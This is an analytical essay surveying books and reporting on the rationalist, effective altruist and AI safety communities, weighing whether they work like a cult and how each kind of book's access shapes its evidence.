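# Books and Ethnographies on the Rationalist and AI Safety Community, and Whether It Works Like a Cult

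## The community, the charge and the kinds of book

The rationalist community grew up in the late 2000s around a handful of blogs about clear thinking and is centred in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members try to form accurate beliefs and make decisions that achieve their aims, and many fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity. The community shares many members with two other groups. Effective altruists (EAs) use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. The AI safety community consists of the people and organisations working to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI. Journalists, critics and anthropologists have written about all three groups since the 2010s, and many have asked whether this social world works like a cult.

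The rationalist bloggers prize evidence, so their "rationalism" has little to do with the school of Descartes, which ranked reason above the senses. Their favourite tool is Bayesian probability, which treats a belief as a number that should change as evidence comes in. Suppose a rationalist gives a new drug a 50 per cent chance of working, then reads a trial result that is four times as likely if the drug works as if it fails. The odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, so the belief should rise to 80 per cent. Rationalists profess to hold every belief this way, which is the opposite of dogma. That is partly why the cult charge stings and why writers enjoy making it.

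### From a blog to the AI companies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the community's oldest institution and predates its blogs. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, it spent several years mainly writing for the public, courting intellectuals and co-hosting a conference called the Singularity Summit. Its central figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. In the early 2000s, according to MIRI's own history, he came to see that giving a smarter-than-human machine human values would be a problem in its own right, which researchers now call alignment.

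In 2006 Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and others began writing on Overcoming Bias, which *A Brief History of LessWrong* describes as a group blog about getting one's beliefs closer to reality in spite of biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. In 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new community site, LessWrong, and seeded it with his long series of daily essays, known as the Sequences. MIRI's history counts these essays as part of his "field-building", since they drew readers towards the AI problem as well as teaching them to reason. His *Harry Potter* fan fiction of nearly 700,000 words also drew readers towards the problem, and The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* calls the story his main means of recruiting. In 2013 a Bay Area psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander started Slate Star Codex, which most accounts also treat as a founding blog of the community.

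By then the community was moving offline. Members of the LessWrong circle founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley in 2012 to teach the techniques in workshops. Others set up group houses, beginning with Benton House, whose purpose was to recruit talented young rationalists. One resident, Mike Blume, told Ozy Brennan, in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, that he had arrived depressed and unemployed, and got himself out of bed by reflecting that the "lightcone", roughly the whole reachable future, depended on his learning to program. He did learn, and found his first programming job. According to the site's *History of Less Wrong*, many core members stopped posting around 2013, partly because the Bay Area scene had grown. A reporter could have found the community in a comment section in 2009, but five years later would have had to ask for access to its houses,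 workshops and offices. Activity on the site fell so far in 2015 and 2016 that some people declared it dead, until a new team under Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017. Its present owner, Lightcone Infrastructure, also runs a conference centre, Lighthaven.

Effective altruism has separate origins in Oxford. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to the most effective charities. Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describe the idea as treating charity like a maths problem. The method is to compare expected values, where expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. A programme certain to save 100 lives therefore ranks below one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million,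 which has an expected value of 1,000 lives.

Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in deciding what to do now, puts much larger numbers into the same calculation. If all the people who might ever live count, even a small cut in the risk of extinction can matter more than a large number of malaria nets. The argument is weak because nobody can measure the probabilities involved, but it persuaded part of the movement to shift from global health to AI. Herb Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. He also notes that *Time* found deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although neither of the siblings who run the company, Dario and Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.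 Many adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often in safety work. In *EA Safety*, Venkatesh Rao (2026), a blogger who has been the rationalists' neighbour for nearly twenty years, describes a scene that grew from a "mere blog" into a set of institutions shaping the future of AI. He used to ignore it, but now thinks it is too consequential to ignore.

In a 2024 survey that Nolan and Forlini cite, effective altruists were 69 per cent male, 75 per cent white and 70 per cent left-leaning, with an average age of 32. Rationalists are less libertarian than their reputation suggests. Sheon Han, in *Rat Traps*, calls a 2024 survey of readers of Alexander's later blog the nearest thing to a census of the community. About 20 per cent of respondents chose "libertarian", against 35 per cent "liberal" and 30 per cent "social democratic". Rationalists, effective altruists and AI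 safety researchers overlap, but many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and have no interest in the Sequences, and many AI safety researchers belong to neither movement. Some critics nonetheless put the whole lineage under one acronym, TESCREAL.

### Why the word "cult" stuck

When reporters call a group a cult, they evoke a set of stereotypes. *Don't call it a cult*, ReligionLink's guide for journalists, lists them: a charismatic leader, rituals and robes, prophecies of the end times, and reclusive habits. Apart from the robes, the rationalists match this list fairly well. Their founder wrote a canon that newcomers are told to read. They prophesy that a machine will either kill everyone or, if the right people solve the problem in time, bring about a magnificent future. Many of them live together. They also give money to the cause, and the effective altruists' pledge is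 a tenth of income, the same share as a tithe.

The community even has liturgy. A writer for The New Atlantis attended a "Secular Solstice" in New York in 2018, where participants lit battery-operated candles and then turned them off to symbolize the snuffing out of superstition. The room was supposed to be totally dark, but one candle would not go out. Participants were meant to meditate on the finality of death, the non-existence of God and the one remaining hope, which was to support, with money or otherwise, scientific attempts to prolong life or abolish death.

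Yudkowsky anticipated the charge in *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, a 2007 essay from the Sequences. He argued that any group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultishness unless its members constantly work against it, even if the cause is good or the group calls itself rational. He wanted people to ask how cultish a group is, and where, rather than whether it is a cult. A person can warn against cultishness and still belong to a cultish group, so the essay doesn't prove, as admirers may think, that the community was on guard from the start. Several of Brennan's interviewees thought the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult, but Brennan found little sign that Yudkowsky wanted to run one. Yudkowsky has kept his distance from the group houses and organisations, and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

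In the autumn of 2026, "cult" became a term of political attack. After AI company leaders called for slower AI development, Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism by name. An AFP report from that November, eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), quotes the *New York Post* on a "wacky cult" and the *Daily Caller* on an "AI Doomsday Cartel". Later that month, the headline of Matthew d'Ancona's *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (2026) applied the word to a company rather than a movement. Older scandals had made such attacks easier, including the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been effective altruism's most famous donor, and the deaths linked to the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the rationalists.

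### Three charges in one word

Scholars of religion mostly avoid the word "cult". Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024), in *The C Word*, report that their field has no agreed definition, and advise asking what a given speaker means by it: strange beliefs, a deceitful leader, a high-control environment, or just politics the speaker dislikes. They make an exception for survivors of abuse who find that the word helps them describe what happened to them. Books and articles on the rationalists use the word in three senses, and a writer who has evidence for one often treats it as evidence for the others.

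One charge is that the group's doctrine is closed to evidence, so that nothing could count against it and members treat doubt as a defect in the doubter. The test is whether members can name something that would change their minds, and whether any have in fact changed their minds. Strange beliefs alone don't prove the charge. Thomas and Graham-Hyde remind their students that many respectable people in Britain believe a man walked on water. The AI prophecy makes the charge hard to judge, because if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, and a forecaster whose date passes can name a later one.

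Another charge is that the group takes over members' lives, supplying their jobs, homes, friends, lovers and purpose, so that anyone who leaves loses all of these at once. *Characteristics of Cults and Cultic Groups*, from ICSA, an association that studies cults, treats extreme demands on followers' time as central to cult life. The sociologist Janja Lalich, in *Cultic Characteristics*, lists members being required to cut ties with family and friends. That requirement makes her item hard to apply here, because young people who move to an expensive city to work on one problem with others like them can end up just as cut off without anyone requiring it.

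The most serious charge is control, meaning that a leader or inner circle can compel members through money, secrets, shame, sex or threats. Lalich's list includes a leader who answers to no outside authority. *Cults, Coercion, and Contumely* reproduces a definition from a 1985 conference. Under that definition, even "great or excessive devotion" does not make a group a cult unless the group also uses manipulative or coercive techniques that serve its leaders' goals, at members' actual or possible expense.

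Belonging, belief and control can vary separately. In an invented example, eight rowers share a house, train twice a day, go out only with one another and have lost touch with everyone they knew at school. The squad looks like a cult on belonging. It does not look like one on belief, because the rowers drop their new stroke within a week when the stopwatch shows it is slower. Nor does it on control, because they elect their coach each spring, he holds none of their money, and a rower who quits in March still comes to dinner in April. If the coach began to keep their wages and decide whom they could telephone, the squad would look like a cult on control too, even if nobody's beliefs about rowing changed.

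So no single fact can settle whether the rationalists are a cult. Another essay from the Sequences mocks the member who reads that cults use sleep deprivation and is reassured because his own group lets people sleep. Critics make the opposite mistake when they infer from a shared canon that a tyrant is in charge. *Cult, New Religious Movement, or Minority Religion?*, on the site Alternative Considerations of Jonestown & Peoples Temple, suggests speaking of "cult-like behavior" instead, a phrase that can also fit fraternities, megachurches and sales teams. It also matters whether the charge is against the whole movement or a small group within it. Effective altruism has no leader, and the head of its best-known organisation told AFP that its ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them. The lack of a leader is a fair defence against the claim that one man controls the movement,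 but it has no bearing on what might go on in a particular house or office.

### How the kinds of book differ

Evidence about belief, belonging and control turns up in different places, and the kinds of book differ in where their authors look.

For an access book, a writer interviews the leading figures with their permission, visits their homes and offices, and reports what they say and how they seem. Readers get first-hand portraits and the members' beliefs in their own words, but the members choose what to show. ICSA warns that some groups coach members in talking to visitors, and that the outer circles can look attractive while abuse happens closer to the centre. A friendly visit is therefore weak evidence against coercion, though it may be good evidence of what the group believes.

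The writer of a polemic argues that the subjects' ideas are false or harmful. The writer works mainly from what the subjects have published in books, blog posts, interviews and talks, and needs nobody's permission to do so. Readers can check the quotations, which is an advantage, and the rationalists have left an enormous written record to quote from. But published texts don't show how many people believed the ideas or rearranged their lives around them.

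Business and true-crime narratives start from a disaster and work backwards. The author rebuilds events scene by scene from court filings, leaked messages and interviews with people who were there. These books are the most likely to contain proof of coercion, since a court can compel testimony that a visitor would never hear. Their drawback is selection, because nobody writes such a book about a group house where people lived uneventfully and then moved out. Witnesses also have legal or personal reasons for telling the story their way.

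In immersion journalism, the writer joins in workshops, parties or rituals and usually tells the story in the first person. Academic ethnography also involves taking part, but its methods are stricter. The researcher typically stays for months or years, obtains consent, keeps systematic notes, disguises informants and writes to answer a question in anthropology or sociology, where a verdict of "cult" would count as a failure of analysis. A long stay is the best way to learn how belonging feels day to day, but it is slow, and outsiders can't check the stories of disguised informants. People also use the term "ethnography" loosely. The New Atlantis applies it to the journalist Tom Chivers's book on the rationalists, although the book is based on reporting.

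The ethnographer's main method is participant observation, which means taking part in a group's activities while recording them. It is hard to be fully absorbed in a ritual and take good notes on it at the same time. In an extreme case from outside this community, Len Oakes studied the psychology of charismatic leaders for *Prophetic Charisma* during his eleven years as a member of a charismatic commune.

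Positionality is an author's relation to the people studied, and its effect on what the author notices and is told. Brennan and Han wrote about the community from different positions, both in the magazine *Asterisk*. Brennan is a rationalist, and discloses that the ten or more people interviewed included exes, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. Most reporters would consider those ties too close, but few could have got such candid answers from a community that is often hostile to outsiders. Brennan found a mostly functional community that had nonetheless hosted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which did their members serious harm. Han read the community's blogs from 2015 but never went to a meetup, judged the blogs as writing, and concluded that the community was turning into a "fandom", which is tamer than a cult.

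## Tom Chivers and the view that rationalists are strange but not a cult

Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, published *The AI Does Not Hate You* in June 2019, and Hachette reissued it in paperback as *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review*, called it the "first-ever book-length examination of the modern rationalist community". Chivers, who had access to the community, asks outright whether the rationalists are a cult and answers that they aren't. The original title comes from Yudkowsky's statement that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but can use your atoms for something else. According to Paul Crowley, a Google engineer who appears in the book, many people expected from the title a book about how good AI is.

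### How Chivers got in

Chivers was a fan of the rationalists' writing before he reported on them. In 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for the *Telegraph*. Other reviewers joked about the Terminator, but Chivers, who has a philosophy degree, understood the argument that a machine might do exactly what its makers told it to and still not do what they wanted. Crowley emailed to congratulate him and suggested further reading. Chivers finished the Sequences, then started on the whole back catalogue of Slate Star Codex. In *Are you a wamb or a nerd?* (2022), he told the podcaster Spencer Greenberg that this was when he reached "peak obsession". In 2016 he wrote about DeepMind's program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol, and a literary agent told him that the rationalists sounded like a good subject for a book.

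Chivers flew to California, stayed in a "grim Airbnb above a nightclub in Berkeley" and tried to get people to talk to him. He also went to meetups there and in London, and drew on the community's huge online archive. Yudkowsky refused an interview but agreed to answer technical questions, by Skype according to Aaronson and by email according to Chivers. Either way, Chivers couldn't question Yudkowsky about Yudkowsky's own standing in the community, although he is the first person one would want to question about the charge of control.

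Ordinary members were wary too. When Chivers introduced himself on the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit, one user warned the others that he was planning a hatchet job. Scott Alexander replied that Chivers seemed reasonable, and offered to bet $1,000, payable to charity, that an independent judge would find the book fair. The user conceded a couple of years later. Offering a bet was a very rationalist way to settle the dispute, because it turned a suspicion into a prediction that could be proved wrong. It also meant that one of the book's main subjects had publicly vouched for its author before anyone had read it.

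Chivers had expected small talk at the meetups, but people sat down with their pizza and went straight to AI risk or whether we live in a simulation. His nervous jokes fell flat. The London group spent about an hour of its 90-minute meeting settling rules about who could speak. In Berkeley, the researcher Katja Grace pointed out that he had just given two incompatible reasons for writing the book. Another researcher, Buck Shlegeris, told Chivers he was confident the book would be good if he could jump into Chivers's body and write it himself.

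Chivers attributes this to nerdiness, by which he means caring more about being correct than about social harmony. The bluntness is some evidence against calling the community a cult. Manipulative groups often overwhelm newcomers with affection, which people who study cults call love-bombing, and the rationalists did close to the opposite. But Chivers came as a journalist, and they may have treated a promising recruit differently.

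### The chapters on the "dark sides"

The table of contents at Barnes & Noble lists four chapters under the heading "Dark Sides": "Are they a cult?", "You can't psychoanalyse your way to the truth", "Feminism" and "The Neoreactionaries". They take up about 30 of the book's 272 pages, and the cult chapter takes 14. Chivers spends about 80 pages on how an AI might come to destroy humanity, because he most wants to know whether the rationalists are right. Aaronson admires him for this, and knows of almost no other outsider who has judged the community's ideas by how true they are rather than how quirky or offensive.

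Reviewers of the book noticed the prophecy first. In *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?* (*The Spectator*, 2019), Steven Poole wonders whether the rationalists are another millenarian movement, meaning one that expects the present world to end and something wholly different to follow, or, in a sceptic's phrase, a "sex cult".

The sceptic's phrase points to polyamory, the practice of having several romantic partners with everyone's knowledge. Chivers told Greenberg that he could hardly leave it out of the book. Greenberg, who knows the community well, said that polyamory is much more common there than in most places, but that only a minority practise it. In the book, Chivers remarks that many people would find it difficult not to be jealous. The blogger Peter McCluskey, mostly an insider since 2012, responds in *Book review* (2019) that his own jealousy disappeared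 when his Bay Area circles took up polyamory or something like it, shortly before the rationalists became a distinct culture. If that is right, rationalists adopted the practice from their surroundings rather than from a leader, which counts against the sceptic. His account is less reassuring about social pressure, because it describes how a change in the people around him changed what he felt.

The reviewer Ajit Balakrishnan, in *Saving the world from AI?*, repeats a description of Yudkowsky as "strange, irascible and brilliant". Yudkowsky told Chivers by email that most people aren't smart enough to apply utilitarianism (the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall) case by case, and should follow rules instead. Chivers suspected that "most people" included him. The remark was haughty, but the advice is a safeguard, since a person who follows it will not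 break an ordinary moral rule merely because a calculation seems to favour doing so.

In the book, Chivers calls Yudkowsky and the rationalists "thoroughgoing utilitarians", but McCluskey disagrees. He says leading rationalists judge acts by their consequences and like to calculate, but most avoid committing to any one moral system and worry about whether they are maximising the right thing. The disagreement matters because people who believed without reservation that the end justifies the means, and that the end was humanity's survival, could excuse almost any treatment of one another.

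Crowley has given his own view of the danger, though about effective altruism, a movement he is friendly to. Someone had scored it against a checklist of cult traits and given it half a point for teaching that exalted ends justify unethical means. Crowley thought it deserved a quarter of a point at most. The scorer had given no points for leaders who use guilt to control members, but Crowley conceded that the movement deserved at least a quarter of a point for that.

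Crowley scored a whole movement, but a group can score differently at its centre and its edge. Chivers described the rationalists to Greenberg as concentric circles. In the middle are people who live in Berkeley group houses and get all their income from within the community. At the edge are people who have read Slate Star Codex a few times, most of whom wouldn't call themselves rationalists. The claim that the community takes over people's lives is easy to reject for the outer circles but much harder for the inner one.

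In *Discussion thread: The AI Does Not Hate You by Tom Chivers*, a reader who was responsible for the LessWrong brand reported that Chivers sensibly discusses whether the community is a cult and decides "no". The reasons Chivers gave Greenberg for thinking well of the community mostly concern belief. He borrows the writer Kevin Simler's idea that people hold many beliefs because their friends reward them for it, much as a firm in a corrupt town might employ the mayor's nephew. On this theory, rationalists reward one another for reasoning well and admitting mistakes, so a member can gain standing by dropping a belief. Chivers hopes this is true, and wonders whether he believes it only because he would like to. As a drawback, Greenberg pointed out that some people are afraid to post on LessWrong in case others tear their arguments to shreds.

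Aaronson offers some support from experience. Chivers kept raising objections that would have refuted the rationalists' worldview if they had been correct, and the rationalists relished this instead of storming off. That is good evidence against the crude form of the cult charge, in which members treat doubt as disloyalty. It is weaker evidence that they change their minds, since people can enjoy arguing for years without changing their views.

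The book also contains material for a subtler version of the charge. Chivers ends his seven chapters on biases with what he calls the most important one, that knowing about biases can make you more biased. A reader who has learned the names of many fallacies can find one in every argument he dislikes without looking for them in his own. A community that teaches those names could become very good at explaining away criticism. McCluskey thinks Chivers glosses over this problem, and adds that many people who learned rationalism only from reading did roughly the same.

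Critics can make the same mistake about the rationalists, and the title of the next chapter, "You can't psychoanalyse your way to the truth", is a fair answer to them. The futurist David Wood, in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World* (2019), describes writers who dismiss people worried about AI as egotists, or as mere philosophers and businessmen, and he treats "cult" as the extreme form of that dismissal. Poole, who is much less friendly to the rationalists, agrees that even if they are a cult, the risk might deserve attention, as the risk of a large asteroid does. In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) reprints, Chivers credits the rationalists with making AI risk respectable, and sees a "small but non-negligible probability" that people will one day say they saved the world. But a movement could do that and still mistreat the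 people in it.

The two remaining chapters are short and deal with politics. Aaronson is the main case in "Feminism". In 2014 he wrote a comment on his blog about how terrified he had been of approaching women as a young man, and some feminist bloggers harshly criticized him for it. Chivers found the comment "thoughtful and rather sweet", and he explains Scott Alexander's long defence of Aaronson, who is his friend. "The Neoreactionaries" is about anti-democratic bloggers, one of whom, Mencius Moldbug, had posted on Overcoming Bias. Chivers argues that people whom nobody else will talk to seek out a forum that debates every idea politely. Tolerating them may be a serious failing in a community, but it would be odd for a cult, since a group with a closed doctrine would have thrown them out.

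The same LessWrong reader thought both chapters were sensible and said that they "basically give the sort of defense that Scott Alexander would give". The reader didn't mean this as criticism, but Chivers had ended up close to the position of one of his own subjects on a disputed question. The thread also mentions community gossip, passed on by an interviewee, about a woman to whom online commenters had been unkind. Chivers names nobody, and the reader's only complaint was that he said this had happened on LessWrong when it had happened on Slate Star Codex.

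### The children and the double crux

Chivers titled his introduction "I don't expect your children to die of old age", quoting Crowley. Church Times' *Mind of its own* (2019) reports that the words haunted Chivers, who found himself in tears during his research. They can mean that an AI may kill the children before they grow old, or that it may cure ageing. Chivers returns to the happier meaning in the passage about saving the world, where he imagines his children reaching the stars with the help of a friendly superintelligence. The two meanings resemble a preacher's damnation and paradise, though Crowley offered his words as a forecast.

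The other scene comes near the end, in a chapter called "The internal double crux". Double crux is a technique CFAR teaches for disagreements, in which two people look for the crux, the single point their dispute depends on. Chivers gave Greenberg the example of school uniforms. If one person favours them only because she thinks they reduce bullying, good evidence that they don't should change her mind, so the two can stop arguing about uniforms and look into whether they reduce bullying. In the internal version, one person does this with two conflicting views of their own.

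Chivers was torn about the danger from AI, and he did the exercise with Anna Salamon, the head of CFAR. He told her "I'm scared for my children". The *Times Literary Supplement* called this "a resonant moment" in a review that Hachette quotes. Chivers warns his readers that the exercise sounds "a bit mystical and self-helpy", but insists that it isn't.

One member of the group frightened Chivers about his children, and the head of one of its organisations then helped him explore the fear. This will trouble a suspicious reader, but the technique proves little, because therapists and priests also lead people towards what frightens them most. The leaders of a coercive group would then use the confession to ask for money or obedience, or to threaten the person who made it. Chivers went home to London and wrote what he liked. He has since said that he donates to malaria and deworming charities,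 because he doubts that his money would make a difference to AI research.

The scenes are therefore better evidence about Chivers than about the community. They show that the case for AI risk can make a sceptical journalist fear for his children, and they help to explain why clever people rearrange their careers around it. They show only that two prominent rationalists spoke to him frankly and that one of them gave him her time. He wasn't a typical visitor, because he had read most of the rationalist canon before he arrived. His position also differed from that of a 22-year-old who has moved to Berkeley because of the same fear and now depends on people who share it for work and rent.

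Chivers told Greenberg that he now argues differently, is less sure of his own beliefs and spends more time with rationalists, effective altruists and expert forecasters. He still didn't call himself a rationalist, because he thought that meant living much more of his life in the community, and most of his friends were still from school or journalism. An effective altruist had told him that everyone had been nervous about the book, and by Chivers's account the community "slightly welcomed" him once it proved not to be a hatchet job.

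### What the insiders thought, and whom a visitor meets

Insiders liked the book. Aaronson called it a triumph and had heard of rationalists giving copies to their relatives to explain how they had chosen to spend their lives. In 2021, when the *New York Times* ran its disputed article on Scott Alexander, Aaronson still recommended Chivers as the better guide in *A grand anticlimax*. McCluskey, who normally avoids books by science writers, found this one careful if not quite deep. His main complaint was that it covered so little of what CFAR taught. He thought the internal double crux was perhaps 3 per cent of the material, and compared Chivers to a blind man giving a very clear description of the upper half of an elephant's trunk. Chris Leong's *Book Review* likewise praises the book as an introduction but notes that it reduces CFAR to little more than double crux. This gap matters in a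 book that tries to settle whether rationalists are a cult, because CFAR's workshops were where strangers worked on each other's habits of mind in person.

Aaronson was hardly neutral about a book that takes his side. He had once found the community's "cultier aspects" repellent, and had toyed with renaming his blog "More Wrong". He lists four things that drew him closer: finding out who his friends were when the bloggers attacked him, the progress of machine learning, the rise of Scott Alexander, and some research papers on AI risk that interested him. He now answers the charge that the rationalists are a cult by calling Alexander, with his constant doubts and self-mockery, "perhaps the least culty cult leader in human history". A commenter under the review observed that friendship and good blog posts are reasons to join a social club, and that one would expect more substantial reasons for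 joining an intellectual movement. Aaronson still didn't know whether AI was a risk worth worrying about, even over the next 500 years. His case suggests that loyalty can draw a person in well before belief does, and it shows that he could be welcome without sharing the community's central fear.

McCluskey ends by wishing that Chivers and Yudkowsky would write a book together, and says that this one is a close substitute. He means it as praise, but a critic could use it against the book. Aaronson foresaw the complaint that Chivers must be a "closet rationalist". A more damaging objection is that a sympathetic writer meets the members who are best able to explain themselves. Crowley guided Chivers, Alexander vouched for him, and most of his sources were well-known people who were used to defending their views. People who had left in distress, or who had junior jobs and something to lose, had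 less reason to talk to a stranger whom their seniors had approved. Some of them had doubts. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, a former MIRI researcher recalls that as early as 2015 there were "ambient concerns" that the institute was a cult, because a small set of people there believed in an unusual ideology, which said that the future of the world depended on a group that included many of them.

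The best reply is that this selection does little to weaken Chivers's findings on belief. If a doctrine is closed, its ablest defenders should reveal that under questioning, so they are the right people to question. Chivers understood the arguments well enough to press on their weak points, which a hostile visitor who had read nothing could not have done. He could also compare what people told him with years of their public writing. He looked for dissent too, and quotes Robin Hanson describing the kind of people who started the movement as creative types, "full of themselves", who had to do everything differently.

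The reply doesn't cover control, which a friendly visit is unlikely to reveal. Chivers's general impression has held up, since Brennan later reached much the same view of the community as a whole. But the harm Brennan found was in small groups, some of which later turned abusive or violent, and a reporter visiting meetups and well-known figures in 2017 had little chance of seeing inside them.

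## Later reporters inside the AI scene: Silver, Roose, Lovely and Sun

When Chivers visited Berkeley, he could sit down for pizza with many of the people who feared AI. By 2026 many of them, and others who had absorbed their ideas, worked at companies with lawyers and press offices. d'Ancona accuses one of these companies, Anthropic, of hypocrisy rather than coercion, contrasting its "trillion-dollar IPO" (its first sale of shares to the public) with its "pious claims" about averting an apocalypse. Four writers reported on this richer scene between 2024 and 2026. Its members' beliefs now affected what the companies built, so the writers had more to find out than whether the members were odd.

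### Who they were and how they got in

Nate Silver, an election forecaster and former professional poker player, wrote *On the Edge* (2024) about people who take calculated risks. He interviewed gamblers, venture capitalists and AI researchers, as well as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Silver groups them in a tribe he calls the River, whose members think in probabilities and enjoy competition. He contrasts it with the Village, his name for the liberal establishment in universities, the press and government. He places rationalists and effective altruists "Upriver", among the people who supply the tribe with ideas. Silver considers himself a member of the River, so he approached them as a partial insider.

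Kevin Roose spent a decade as a technology columnist at the *New York Times*. His book *The AGI Chronicles*, published in October 2026, is a history of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can outdo people at almost anything. According to the American publisher's description on NetGalley, he drew on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on unpublished company documents. He had written about a community of believers before, in a book his website describes as a memoir of a semester undercover at Liberty University, an evangelical college. Unlike the students there, the executives he interviewed about AGI knew he was a reporter and could choose what to tell him with that in mind.

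Early reviewers praised Roose's access without asking what he gave up to get it. Kirkus Reviews (2026) called the book the best single explainer of how AI came about, though the reviewer mistakenly thought AGI stood for "artificial generative intelligence". Macmillan Library's *Starred Review Roundup (9/2/2026)* (2026) quotes *Publishers Weekly* on a "clear-eyed, deeply reported" account, but Macmillan published the book and chose the quotation. Ray Kurzweil, who also praised the book before publication, is not a disinterested judge, since he has predicted for decades that humans and machines will merge. Roose concludes, in a line quoted by Kirkus Reviews, that "we are running out of time to align them with our values". He therefore shares the AI safety community's main worry, which may have helped him understand his sources but may also have made him gentler with them.

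The journalist Garrison Lovely is closer still to the AI safety community. In *Obsolete* (2026), he argues against the whole attempt to build machines that can replace human workers, drawing on hundreds of conversations with researchers, advocates and industry insiders, including Yudkowsky. Before publication he asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, to order copies, post reviews, run reading groups and introduce him to podcast hosts or members of Congress. Few writers would ask this of people they meant to expose. But he also invited the Forum to criticise the book in public, and warned that it was not orthodox AI safety for a lay audience. Because he needed the safety community's help, readers can reasonably discount his kinder remarks about it and should give his criticisms more weight.

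Jasmine Sun has not written a book. She left her product manager job at the newsletter company Substack in 2025 and now lives in San Francisco and writes about the AI scene there. Sun calls her work an "anthropology of disruption" and describes it as interviewing AI researchers, eavesdropping at house parties and working out what it all means for everyone else. She has a sociology degree and says she belongs to no camp. Her method is journalism, though, and she has no outside editor. For one project she asked researchers at the leading AI companies, some of them friends and some strangers, to each spend an hour giving her their broadest views on AI off the record. This probably got her franker answers than Roose's executives would give under their own names, but nobody else can check them.

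### What the builders believe

Silver distinguishes effective altruists from rationalists, two groups that outsiders often treat as one. He presents effective altruists as more diplomatic, comfortable in universities and philanthropy, and careful of their reputation. He presents rationalists as more quarrelsome and more willing to follow an argument into taboo subjects. Both groups reason by expected value, as poker players do. A player who must pay $100 for a chance at a $300 pot should call whenever the chance of winning is above 25 per cent, even if the hand will probably lose.

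The comparison supports the rationalists' claim to hold no dogma, but betting on AI differs from playing poker. A poker player learns within minutes whether he has lost, whereas a forecast of human extinction can remain unresolved for decades. A poker player also bets his own chips. Sun sympathizes with the public's anger at the industry and thinks people are right to suspect that some in Silicon Valley are gambling with other people's jobs and perhaps their lives.

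Sun described these gamblers in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, recorded on 4 June 2026. She had asked researchers what they would tell an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost all of them, libertarian or left-wing, said they had no idea, because they expected few jobs to be left. She said it was also not uncommon for them to estimate a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone. Sun felt she probably wouldn't build AI if she believed these things, so she asked the researchers why they did.

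The most common answer was hope that AI would cure diseases, make goods cheap and free people from degrading work, and the researchers thought a few bad years were worth it. Sun was more disturbed by the answer that somebody was going to build superintelligence anyway. A worried researcher at Anthropic could reason that if the company dropped out, OpenAI, Google and xAI would carry on, so it was better to stay and make the technology a little safer. Many also wanted what Sun calls their "bag", a financial stake in the future before it arrived.

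The argument from inevitability is the nearest thing in her reporting to a closed doctrine. If researchers at every company believe the others will continue, they all continue, even if each of them would prefer that everyone stop. Nobody tests the belief, because testing it would mean leaving the race. But the belief may be a sound judgement about any one company's rivals, in which case holding it isn't a sign of a cult.

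Sun also gives evidence against the larger claim that technology follows a fixed path. She points out that DeepMind nearly ran out of money in its early days, when investors thought its founders were mad. Luke Nosek of the venture firm Founders Fund backed it because he believed AGI was possible. Her later example is Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies, which goes against its commercial interest. If a few people's private convictions can have such effects, the people who call the future inevitable are among those best placed to change it.

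A smaller group hold what Sun calls "successionist-lite" views. They don't mind, or would even prefer, a world in which AIs make most of the decisions. At a conference full of people worrying about humanity's future, one man told her he was more worried that the "monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge. Another influential figure said he was more interested in what AIs would do with one another in 1,000 years than in what happened to people next year. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, wondered whether this was posturing by people who enjoy being edgy. Sun granted some hyperbole, but thinks such jokes let people say what would otherwise be taboo. She doesn't think the view is common inside the companies. Still, it is hard to describe the scene as one faith when its members disagree about whether humans should stay in control at all.

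Lovely argues that the safety community defines the problem too narrowly. Its researchers mostly work on technical alignment, which means getting a machine to do what its makers want, and sometimes on whether the makers want the right things. Lovely adds an economic problem, that competing companies will do only as much alignment as helps them compete, and a geopolitical one, that fear of foreign rivals drives everyone to cut corners. He argues that a technical solution would be neither necessary nor sufficient. A company with perfectly obedient machines could still use them to put most people out of work.

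He also admits that he had long softened his proposals so that serious people wouldn't think him naive. He persuaded himself that stopping was feasible only while researching the book, partly by reading about the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, and the change left him more alarmed than before. His earlier caution is a small piece of evidence that concern for respectability, as well as argument, can decide which proposals writers near the safety community put forward.

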